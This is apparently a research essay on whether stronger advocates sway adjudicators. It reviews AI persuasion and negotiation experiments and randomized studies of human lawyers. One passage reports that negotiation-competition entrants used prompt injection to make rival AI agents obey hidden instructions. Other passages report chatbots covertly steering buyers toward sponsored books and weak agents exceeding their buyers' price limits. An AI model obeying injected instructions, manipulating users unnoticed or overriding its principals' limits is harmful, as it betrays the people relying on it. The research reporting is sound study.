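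*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm to listeners directly. People took a ten-question quiz that paid for correct answers while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders also earned more if they succeeded.

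| Who advised the quiz taker | Accuracy when steered towards the right answer | Accuracy when steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. If an adviser is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, people advised by humans also average 70.2%, and people advised by Claude average about 69%. Claude's extra skill did more harm when it misled people than good when it helped them. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when an AI judge heard a single adviser. This is a bad sign for disputes in which only one community has a capable advocate.

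Quiz takers became warier of Claude over time. At first, they followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. After people had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. An adjudicator that remembered each community's advocates might become wary in the same way, but only if it sometimes knew the answer itself, because on hard questions it can't tell when an advocate is wrong.

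Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The 2026 experiments do not support this as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them.

### Not noticing the persuasion

People often fail to notice that an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest. Readers using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, while readers talking to a chatbot instructed to promote those books did so 61.2% of the time.

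Only 22.3% of the readers whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. When the researchers told it to hide its intentions, its success rate fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and the share of readers reporting bias fell to 14.6%. Adding a prominent "Sponsored" label and an advance warning to the original chatbot lowered its success rate to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

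The result for labels is the most relevant to adjudication, where advocates are openly partisan. Knowing about the partisanship was not enough to protect these readers. But the other books had no advocate, and choosing the wrong novel matters very little. Salvi and colleagues also found no significant differences between the five leading models they used, so two communities using different top-tier models might be fairly evenly matched as persuaders.

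### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experimental market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals for the employees' belongings without consulting anyone.

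Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

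People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. If the two effects add, an item would sell for $5.13 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, a difference of about a quarter of the mean price.

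In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, which comes close to a side swap. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. These figures cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at choosing whom to deal with.

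The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. Satisfaction was slightly but not significantly higher with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

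This is suggestive but not strong evidence that people don't notice when their agent is worse. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus. The participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and may have cared more about which items they ended up with than about a few dollars. Still, they had seen the results of all four markets side by side, whereas B would normally see only one ruling or settlement and have to guess what a better advocate could have achieved.

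### Models, instructions and tactics

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference in Project Deal. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Their participants wrote instructions for AI agents negotiating the sale of a used Toyota worth between $18,000 and $22,000, and earned more if their agents did well. The content of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in results. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17%, even though the agents knew nothing about the people they represented. According to the researchers'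 slides, better models made "not much of a difference".

Anthropic's experiment compared people who wanted hard bargaining with people who didn't, and most of what each agent knew came from an interview by Claude. Imas and colleagues instead asked people to write a full strategy, which they could test in simulations as often as they liked. A well-tested plan may achieve a lot even if a vague request to be tough achieves little. If so, two communities with the same model could still be unequal advocates because one is better at instructing it, an ability Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency".

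*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) covers a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for bargaining agents. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that warmth was consistently associated with better results, while aggressive agents sometimes got excellent terms but were more likely to end up with no deal. Some entrants did well with prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the other side's AI would obey them. An unscrupulous advocate could try the same on an AI adjudicator.

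Differences between models were much larger among older and smaller ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and houses. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. In a separate test of six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* adds that weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equals.

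Buying agents with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts, although they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. Weak agents also broke their instructions. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a phone and the agent agreed to $900. B's advocate might similarly concede a point without B's authorization.

The opening figure also matters. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), several Gemini models bargained for a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. The weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash gained nothing from going first. These are old models, but the experiment suggests why A would want to give its own estimate of the cost of schooling before B does.

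### From persuasion and bargaining to a ruling

Most of the differences between an adjudicator and the people in these experiments make the adjudicator harder to sway. It applies rules, hears the opposing side, and can check claims against the record. Voters and book buyers are free to choose as they like, and the fair price of a broken bicycle is partly a matter of taste, so Opus's extra $2.68 is evidence of an advantage but not of an error. A ruling against B when B had the better case would be an error.

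When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading matters less to a party persuading an adjudicator, because the adjudicator only has to stay persuaded until it rules. The precedent then stays in force even if the same argument would no longer convince the adjudicator.

The parties also have less control before an adjudicator because they can't refuse a ruling. In a market, B can refuse a bad offer, which limits how much a better agent can take from B.

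The bargaining experiments apply most directly to settlements, but the settlement each side will accept depends on the ruling it expects. Suppose A charges 20,000 for each departing member and would have to drop the charge if it lost. With equal advocates, A would win 40% of the time, so B would expect to pay an average of 8,000 per member and should reject any settlement above that, leaving aside the cost of the case. If A's spending raises its chance of winning to 73%, as in the contest model with r = 1, the expected charge rises to 14,600. B should then accept a charge of 12,000, even if its negotiator is as good as A's. Because the case would settle before reaching the adjudicator, there would be no ruling in which to look for the effect of A's advocates.

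## Human courts: studies that assign lawyers at random

Court records usually show how a case ended even when the parties settled, so researchers can look for an advocate's effect on settlements as well as on rulings. But lawyers and clients choose each other, which makes that effect hard to separate from differences between cases and clients. A lawyer who wins most of her cases may be very good, or she may take only cases that anyone would win. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, suggest that people who manage to find a free lawyer tend to be energetic, persistent and articulate, which would help them win without one.

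A lottery solves this problem by giving each group of lawyers roughly the same share of strong cases and capable clients. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of earlier studies of representation in American civil cases and found only two that they trusted, both randomized. Almost all the others simply compared people who had lawyers with people who didn't.

### Murder cases in Philadelphia

In April 1993 Philadelphia began sending every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit office of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four, and the county paid them. A clerk kept count, so nobody chose who got a public defender. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to compare 3,157 defendants from 1994 to 2005. They found that public defenders cut the murder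 conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

Many defendants changed lawyers after the clerk assigned them, for example because the public defenders had once represented a witness. At formal arraignment, only 59% of those sent to the Defender Association still had a public defender, and so did 16% of those sent to appointed lawyers. Comparing defendants by the lawyers they ended up with would bring back the selection problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared the clerk's original groups, then scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For example, 26.2% of the group sent to appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of the group sent to public defenders, a difference of 6.7 points. Being sent to public defenders raised the share of defendants who had one by only 44 percentage points, so having one lowered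 the rate of life sentences by 6.7 divided by 0.44, or about 15 points. After adjustments for criminal records, charges and other factors, the reduction was 16 points, which is 62% of the 26.2% rate in the group sent to appointed lawyers.

The figure for murder convictions is less secure. The two groups' rates were 56.5% and 54.3%, and the 19% reduction was statistically significant only after the adjustments. It would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of outcomes that Anderson and Heaton tested.

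About 80% of each group were convicted of at least one charge. But public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, which Anderson and Heaton think suggests that these clients accepted lesser charges while the appointed lawyers' clients went to trial and lost. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from good advice and bargaining rather than from persuading a judge or jury. There is also some evidence that public defenders got better results in court. In 89 cases where one defendant had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients. Co-defendants face much the same witnesses and police work, so this comparison is a little like a side swap, although one defendant may be guiltier than the other.

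Anderson and Heaton interviewed twenty judges and lawyers to find out why the results differed so much. One reason was pay. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Two appointed lawyers who worked as long as their counterparts in federal death penalty trials would have earned just over $2 an hour. Appointed lawyers also had a conflict of interest, because they relied on judges for future appointments and those judges had reasons to want quick and cheap trials. They were also more isolated than public defenders, who worked in pairs and could call on their office's own investigators and social workers.

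All of this led the appointed lawyers to prepare less, and could have done so even if they were just as talented. Similarly, B could be the weaker side with the same AI model as A but less computing time.

Anderson and Heaton also applied the usual method of earlier studies to their own data, comparing defendants by the lawyers they actually had and adjusting for what the records showed about the defendants. The estimated reduction in life sentences shrank from 16 points to 5, and the estimated effect on murder convictions disappeared. Selection had made the better lawyers look much less effective than they were, the opposite of what one might expect.

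Smaller differences between lawyers matter too. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied public defenders in Clark County, Nevada, who shared an employer and a pay system and whose office assigned them cases at random. Anderson and Heaton report that each extra year of a lawyer's experience there went with a 1.7% shorter sentence. At that rate, the 31% reduction in the average sentence from having a public defender instead of an appointed lawyer in Philadelphia matches the effect of about 18 years of experience. The comparison is loose, since the average sentence was seven months in the Nevada cases and more than twenty years in Philadelphia. Radha Iyengar (2007) found a 16% difference between public defenders and appointed lawyers in federal courts. The gap may be smaller there because federal courts pay appointed lawyers by the hour.

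### Unemployment appeals in Massachusetts

Greiner and Pattanayak studied disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. An official first decides each claim, and the losing side can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under supervision, had more requests for help with these hearings than it could meet, and it let the researchers decide by lottery who would be offered representation.

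Greiner and Pattanayak found that 76% of claimants who received an offer won, compared with 72% of those who did not. With 207 cases, that gap could easily be luck. The true effect of an offer could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Offers delayed decisions by about sixteen days on average, or twelve after adjustments, because the students needed time to prepare. People whom the first official had wrongly refused therefore waited longer for their money.

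This result measures the effect of being offered representation, rather than of having it. More than 90% of the claimants with an offer had representation, but so did probably 39% of the others, who found help elsewhere. The offer therefore changed whether a claimant was represented in only about half of cases, so a gap of 5 points between the groups would correspond to an effect of 9 or 10 points from representation itself. Greiner and Pattanayak's estimate of that effect ranged from 14 points worse to 23 points better, which they consider too wide to be useful. The experiment gives no evidence that representation helped, but it does not rule out a fairly large benefit.

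The claimants were also unusual. Among those without an offer who were appealing against a refusal, 65% won, compared with 47% statewide. People who phoned the Bureau may have had strong cases or been good at speaking for themselves.

### Two courts, two results

The same researchers, with Jonathan Hennessy, then ran two experiments on evictions in Massachusetts. In both, they compared tenants offered full representation with tenants who could get only limited help.

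Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, report an experiment in a District Court, which hears many kinds of cases. About two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others.

The second experiment took place mainly in a specialist Housing Court. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, had expected full representation to help there too. The 85 occupants who were offered it received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and the 99 others about 1.7. Yet the two groups did about equally well on almost every measure, including whether they kept their homes and how much they had to pay. An experiment of this size could detect only large effects, but it would probably have detected a benefit like the one in the District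 Court.

Randomized experiments in two American juvenile courts had found the same contrast forty years earlier. Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum published them in 1972, calling the two cities Zenith and Gotham. According to Greiner and colleagues, the offer of a lawyer reduced the share of young people found delinquent from 56% to 40% in Zenith but made no discernible difference in Gotham.

### Lawyers and rent money in Memphis

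Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, ran a larger experiment in Memphis, Tennessee, where 91% of landlords in eviction cases have a lawyer and only 5% of tenants do. They offered lawyers to 307 tenants and compared them with 833 who got little more than information about their rights. Without a lawyer, 61% of tenants had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days. Having a lawyer cut this by 22.5 percentage points, although Tennessee law favors landlords.

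Most of that benefit depended on rental aid. During the first part of the experiment, a pandemic relief fund could pay tenants' overdue rent, and lawyers made tenants 24 percentage points more likely to receive it. According to *Right to Counsel* (2025), the Memphis programme's own report, landlords got the full arrears in exchange for dropping the case. After the fund closed in January 2023, lawyers still delayed some judgments, but their effect at 180 days fell by about three quarters, to 8 points, an effect that might have been due to chance. However, other research that Caspi and Rafkin cite found that rental aid by itself had little effect on evictions.

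Even so, in a survey after the fund had closed, with real money at stake, 42% of tenants preferred a lawyer to $1,000 in cash, although their monthly income averaged about $1,400 and a lawyer cost the programme roughly $300. The most common reason, which 63% gave, was that a lawyer would reduce stress. A community might likewise value a capable advocate before the adjudicator even if the advocate rarely changed the ruling.

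Several cities now offer free lawyers to all poor tenants, and researchers have used the gradual introduction of these schemes as a rough substitute for random assignment. Cassidy and Currie did this for New York in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*. According to Smart Cities Dive, their study covered 727,703 cases, and tenants who gained lawyers were 62% less likely to have a judgment for possession against them. Wang, McMurtry and Han (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City’s Tenant Right to Counsel Program*, compared that city with its neighbours and found fewer eviction judgments and fewer default judgments. Courts give default judgments when a tenant fails to respond or appear, so a lawyer can prevent them without being persuasive.

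Comparisons between places are weaker evidence than a lottery, because landlords may change their behaviour once a scheme begins nearby. There is some sign of this in New York, where Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the scheme's introduction. If B's advocates improved, A might likewise raise its other charges.

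### How large the effects are

To compare these results with the contest models, one can work out how far the lawyer multiplied the client's odds of a good outcome.

| Cases | Good outcome | Comparison group | With the lawyer or the offer | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia murders | No murder conviction | 44% | 55% | 1.6 |
| Philadelphia murders | No life sentence | 74% | 90% | 3.2 |
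| Unemployment appeals | Claimant wins | 72% | 76% | 1.3 |
| District Court evictions | Tenant keeps home | 33% | 67% | 4 |
| Memphis evictions | No judgment in 180 days | 39% | 62% | 2.5 |
| Zenith juvenile court | No finding of delinquency | 44% | 60% | 1.9 |

The Philadelphia and Memphis rows give the effect of having the lawyer, and the others give the effect of being offered one. In the contest model, spending four times as much at r = 1 multiplies A's odds by four. For the most unequal AI advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the factor was about two with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and nine with DeepSeek's chat model. So human courts don't seem clearly less sensitive to advocates than the better AI judges. But most of these human experiments compare having a lawyer with having little or no help, which is a wider gap than between two AI models. Only the Philadelphia figures compare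 two sets of qualified professionals.

In all of these experiments, chance decided the lawyer on only one side, and nobody reran a case with the lawyers swapped. The researchers also didn't know who deserved to win, so random assignment can show that lawyers changed the results, but not whether the results got better. Anderson and Heaton's figures would look the same whether Philadelphia's public defenders saved innocent people from prison or won murderers overly light sentences. In the unemployment study, higher reviewers had finally decided about 32 of the cases and upheld the judge in all but one. This is weak evidence of who was right, because reviewers often defer to the first judge.

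### Why lawyers mattered in some courts and not in others

The best-supported explanation is an active judge. In the unemployment appeals, an official had already questioned both sides and collected the documents before any student joined the case. At the hearing, the judge questioned every witness first. Some judges drafted their decisions before reading any written argument. In the Housing Court, employees called housing specialists investigated the facts, answered legal questions, suggested settlement terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Almost every case had to go through a session with a specialist before it could reach the judge. Only 7 of the 137 cases that went to litigation had a hearing with evidence.

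An active judge can cancel a lawyer's effect either by doing what a missing lawyer would have done or by stopping a lawyer who is present from doing anything useful. Stapleton and Teitelbaum thought the second had happened in Gotham, where informal, judge-centred proceedings discouraged lawyers from insisting on rights such as the right to silence. Both kinds of judge would look equally fair in a table of win rates, just as an independent AI judge and a confused one can have the same persuadability score. Greiner and his co-authors did not measure which kind of judge heard the unemployment appeals or the Housing Court cases.

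The two eviction experiments differed in more than the court. In slides comparing them, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy describe the District Court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the Housing Court lawyers as brokers of deals. The District Court programme sought out tenants individually and screened them, while the Housing Court programme took people who called, and its lawyers did little to pick out those who most needed help. With only two courts and several differences between them, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results is due to the housing specialists. The Housing Court lawyers may even have become brokers because the specialists left them little else to do.

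Simple rules might explain the unemployment result, since many of those cases depend on why the job ended. But they cannot explain the eviction results, because both of those experiments took place under Massachusetts eviction law, which Greiner and colleagues say few people would call simple.

Help from other sources makes any effect harder to see, but the Zenith experiment suggests it doesn't hide a large one. About 39% of the young people who weren't offered a lawyer found one anyway, the same share as in the unemployment study, and 18% of those who were offered one went without. The offer still made a 16-point difference. In the Housing Court, the other help may have mattered more. Everyone had attended a class or met a lawyer before the lottery, and more than 80% of those in litigation had filed a formal answer. Over half of those in the comparison group whose cases reached court also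 had a lawyer for the day to negotiate for them. Perhaps the first two hours of a lawyer's time are worth much more than the next ten, which would be good for B, since it could probably afford the equivalent of two hours.

A lawyer may also matter less when the other side has none. The court's records show a lawyer for only 57% of the landlords and other evictors who had already sued when the occupant sought help, so full representation often put the occupant ahead instead of closing a gap. In Memphis, by contrast, nearly all the landlords had lawyers and almost no tenants did, yet giving tenants lawyers achieved much less once the rent money had gone. An unequal contest does not seem to be enough for a lawyer to make a large difference, because a tenant who owes rent under a law that favours landlords may have no good argument to make. This fits Katz's model, in which an extra argument matters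 most in a close case.

Hiring a lawyer can also change what the opponent does. The Harvard students sometimes asked claimants to request their files from their former employers themselves, because a letter from a lawyer might have prompted the employer to bring a lawyer too. If A responded to B's new advocate by hiring a better one, B might pay more and be no better off.

### What a judge can do for a weak side

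An active judge probably helps most when everyone knows beforehand which facts matter. An unemployment judge has to find out why the job ended, and can usually do so by questioning the worker and the employer for an hour. In a dispute over an exit charge, the adjudicator could always ask A for its accounts and whether it ever waives the charge, however weak B's advocate was.

Other evidence comes out only if someone spends time with the people who have it. Anderson and Heaton's interviewees said that public defenders met their clients repeatedly to build trust. A defendant who trusted the lawyer might talk about childhood neglect or abuse, which can lead to a lighter sentence, or might listen to advice to accept a plea bargain. A judge would have little idea what to ask, and the defendant might not want to tell a judge. B's best witnesses, the people whom the charge has kept in A, live among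 neighbours who support it. They may not answer the adjudicator candidly unless someone has first won their trust.

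## Human courts: win rates in case records, including disputes between states

Most of the lottery experiments involved poor people, but the parties in ordinary court records also include banks, railroads and governments, and the records cover more than a century of disputes. Most researchers who count wins in these records are testing the theory Marc Galanter set out in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974).

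Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, such as a person getting divorced, and repeat players, who go often, such as an insurance company. Repeat players usually have more money too, but Galanter noted an exception for the habitual criminal, who has plenty of experience in court and no resources. The claim that experienced and wealthy parties win more often is now called party capability theory.

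Galanter lists several advantages besides better lawyers. A repeat player knows the law well enough to arrange its contracts and conduct in advance, so fewer people have grounds to sue. It can wait out delays and doesn't have to accept a poor settlement. It can also "play for the rules", which means settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting those that might set a good one. Judges may also trust it more, because a party that expects to return to court has a reason to be careful with the facts.

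A could do all of this. It could draft its education charge after studying the adjudicator's last ten rulings, and if B's complaint seemed to threaten the charge, it could quietly refund B's members and keep charging everyone else. A would keep these advantages even if B had an equally good advocate.

### How far ahead the stronger party comes

Judges seldom mention the parties' wealth in their opinions, so researchers rank parties by type, assuming that governments are stronger than businesses and businesses stronger than individuals. This ranking is sometimes wrong, since some tenants are richer than their landlords, and such errors probably make the stronger parties' measured advantage smaller than the real one.

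Appeal courts also uphold most of the decisions they review, so whoever appeals usually loses. To allow for this, researchers calculate a party's net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that it wins minus the share that its opponents win when they appeal against it.

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) introduced the net advantage measure in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, a study of 5,904 decisions by 16 US state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points. The advantage was 9.3 points for landlords, creditors and employers against tenants, debtors and workers. In private disputes, the stronger side's advantage shrank from 6.3 points in the late nineteenth century to 1.8 after 1940, while the share of cases that governments won rose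 from about half to about two thirds.

The gaps were much wider in the federal courts of appeals. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) studied published decisions from 1925 to 1988 and found that the federal government had a net advantage of 25.6 points overall and 34.5 points against individuals. Businesses were only 6.3 points ahead of individuals. The pattern held despite large changes in the judges' politics. The weaker side came out ahead in only one pairing in one period, when individuals did better than businesses in the 1960s.

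The judges of Taiwan's Supreme Court are career officials with nearly identical training. They almost never hold hearings, so the parties have to persuade them on paper, as they might an AI adjudicator. In *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, Chen, Huang and Lin (2014) examined 2,396 civil appeals from 2008 and 2009 and found a net advantage of 5.4 points for the stronger party, almost the same as in the American state courts despite the differences between the courts.

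We can convert these figures into the contest model's terms if we assume that the two sides' cases are equally strong on average and that appeals are equally hard for everyone to win. We then divide the stronger party's odds of winning its own appeals by its opponents' odds of winning theirs, which cancels the difficulty of winning an appeal. As in a side swap, the square root of this ratio is the factor by which being the stronger party multiplies the odds of winning.

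| Court and stronger party | Wins its own appeals | Opponents win theirs | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state supreme courts, stronger party | 42.0% | 36.8% | 1.1 |
| Taiwan Supreme Court, stronger party | 28.4% | 23.0% | 1.2 |
| US courts of appeals, state and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | 1.4 |
| US courts of appeals, federal government | 51.3% | 25.7% | 1.7 |

In the dispute over the education charge, the factor in the first row would raise A's chance of winning from 40% to about 43%, and the factor in the last row would raise it to about 54%. Even the federal government's factor is smaller than the factor of two or more between the most unequal AI advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment.

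The assumption that cases are equally strong is doubtful, though, especially for the federal government. Convicted defendants often appeal at public expense, so they have little reason not to pursue a hopeless appeal. The government's net advantage over individuals was 43.2 points in criminal cases and 26.7 in civil ones. Some of the 1.7 must therefore come from weak appeals against the government, and the rest reflects everything on Galanter's list.

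### Courts where the weaker side does well

Stronger parties do not have an advantage in every court. Songer and colleagues describe an earlier study of 36 years of US Supreme Court decisions, which found that poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments. Success there depended mostly on whether the justices were liberal or conservative. In the Philippine Supreme Court between 1961 and 1986, individuals had a net advantage of 13.7 points and governments a net disadvantage of 10.8. Stacia Haynie, who studied that court, suggested that judges in a developing country may favour the poor to increase the court's public legitimacy. In Israel's High Court of Justice, Yoav Dotan found that stronger parties were no more successful than weaker ones who had a lawyer.

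Judges can also favour stronger parties. Chen and colleagues studied appeals to Taiwan's Supreme Court, which dismissed 61% of them without ruling on their merits. They found that the court strongly favoured government litigants when it chose which appeals to hear, and that party capability could not fully explain this. They think the judges see themselves as part of the government.

A lopsided win rate may therefore come mostly from the judge's preferences rather than from advocacy. The judge's sympathy for the weaker side may also cancel out an advantage in advocacy and leave the win rate even. The communities that fund an AI adjudicator could give it a leaning similar to that of a judge who spent a career in A's civil service.

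### How much the lawyers explain

Wheeler and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the effect of lawyers from the effect of their clients' strength. They sorted private disputes by whether each side had a lawyer working alone or a law firm. Weaker parties won 30.9% of their appeals when they had a lone lawyer against a firm, and 43.9% when they had a firm against a lone lawyer. But stronger parties were still 5 or 6 percentage points ahead when both sides had the same kind of lawyer. In the most unequal disputes, having a firm against a lone lawyer hardly helped the weaker party, though this comparison rests on only 46 cases.

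*Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and Bowie, 2016) used better data on the lawyers. It combined three measures of a legal team: how many earlier cases the arguing lawyer had handled in those courts, whether that lawyer had attended a leading law school, and how many lawyers worked on the case. Stronger parties had better teams. The federal government's lawyers averaged 57 earlier cases, compared with 11 for large corporations' lawyers.

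They then analysed 4,736 votes by judges between 1997 and 2002. An appellant whose legal team was much better than its opponent's, relative to the sample, was 8 percentage points more likely to win a judge's vote than one whose team was much worse. The gap fell to 4 points when they also accounted for the type of party on each side. The federal government's advantage hardly depended on its lawyers. A judge was 37 points more likely to vote for an appellant if it was the federal government, and 36 points more likely after accounting for the quality of the legal teams.

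Law schools and head counts are crude measures of skill, so the lawyers may deserve more of the credit than this suggests. In interviews with more than 60 judges, Szmer and colleagues repeatedly heard that the government's lawyers were better. Several judges also trusted them more, and one said they often pointed out the arguments on both sides. Others mentioned rules that tell judges to defer to government agencies, which would help the government even if its lawyers were mediocre.

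In *Human Capital in Court*, Nelson and Epstein (2022) avoided the problem of unequal clients by holding one side of the dispute constant. They studied 1,080 US Supreme Court cases from 1980 to 2017 in which one party was the federal government, whose lawyers are consistently good. A third of the opposing lawyers had previously argued before the Court at least once. Nelson and Epstein matched their cases with similar ones argued by first-timers, so that both groups had the same proportions of elite law school graduates, Washington firm lawyers and former Supreme Court clerks, and represented the appealing side equally often.

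In the matched cases, experienced lawyers were about 14 percentage points more likely to win and 11 percentage points more likely to get any one justice's vote. If a first-time lawyer would have won 30% of the time, an increase to 44% multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Public defenders in Philadelphia increased the odds of avoiding a murder conviction by a slightly smaller factor. Connections made no clear difference, as former clerks and lawyers at Washington firms won no more often than others.

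The result for wins is less secure than the result for votes, because it was not statistically significant until the cases were matched. Experienced lawyers may also get stronger cases, and the matching does not measure case strength. Nelson and Epstein reply that lawyers compete so hard to appear before the Court that they will take cases they expect to lose. In about a fifth of the 214 cases they checked, the lawyer who argued the case was not the one who had asked the Court to hear it. These changes were not related to experience or to winning.

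They note that the ideal test would rerun history with a novice in the veteran's place, which is close to a side swap.

Experience seems to help more than money does. Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, studied civil appeals in three of the federal courts of appeals and found that large elite firms and large teams of lawyers did no better than others, all else being equal. They found some evidence that an experienced lead lawyer helps the side defending the original decision. They also found that longer briefs were associated with success for the side appealing, but warn that a long brief may just be a sign that the lower court made many mistakes.

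The evidence on team size is mixed. Szmer, Johnson and Sarver (2007), in *Does the Lawyer Matter?*, analysed 1,042 appeals to the Supreme Court of Canada between 1988 and 2000 and found that larger teams won more often, as did more experienced ones. The honorary title of Queen's Counsel had no such effect. The Canadian and American courts may really differ, or clients in the American cases may have hired large teams when they were in trouble, which would make large teams look less effective than they are. In Taiwan, parties were more likely to hire several lawyers when their opponent was a business or the central government than when it was an individual. A comparison of win rates can't separate the effect of a bigger team from the reasons for hiring it.

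The difference between money and experience could matter for A and B because an AI advocate can read every past ruling before its first dispute, while a human lawyer has to gain experience one case at a time. If the rulings are public, B's advocate can learn much of what A's advocate knows about the adjudicator, though it would still know nothing about A's settlements.

Win rates also leave out part of what a good advocate achieves. One Canadian justice estimated that in about three quarters of cases the better lawyer made no difference to who won, but said a good lawyer might affect how narrow the opinion was. Suppose B wins the dispute over the education charge. The adjudicator might rule that this charge is too high, or that any charge for leaving is an obstruction. Both rulings count as a win for B, but the first would let A keep a slightly lower charge. A skilled advocate might get A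 that ruling in a case it was bound to lose.

### Winning more by choosing cases

Few disputes reach a ruling, and those that do are not representative of the rest. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). If both sides can see who would win, they settle to save the cost of a trial. The remaining disputes are close ones on which the parties disagree, and each side tends to win about half of them. We can then learn very little about the law or the parties from the win rate. This tendency weakens when one side has more at stake, such as a precedent that will affect its other cases. That side will settle more of its doubtful cases and win more than half of those that remain.

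A community can win more often by choosing which disputes to settle, just as it can by hiring a better advocate. Suppose community A has 100 disputes with other communities, and the choice of advocate affects none of them. A has an 80% chance of winning in 50 of the disputes and a 20% chance in the other 50. If all 100 went to a ruling, A would win about 50. But A has seen many such disputes, so it recognizes the weak cases and settles 40 of them. It takes the 50 strong cases and the remaining 10 weak ones to the adjudicator and wins about 42 of the 60, or 70%. In the contest model, a party with an even case and four times its opponent's budget would also win 70% of the time if r were about 0.6. Anyone who saw only the rulings could easily conclude that A was winning because of its money.

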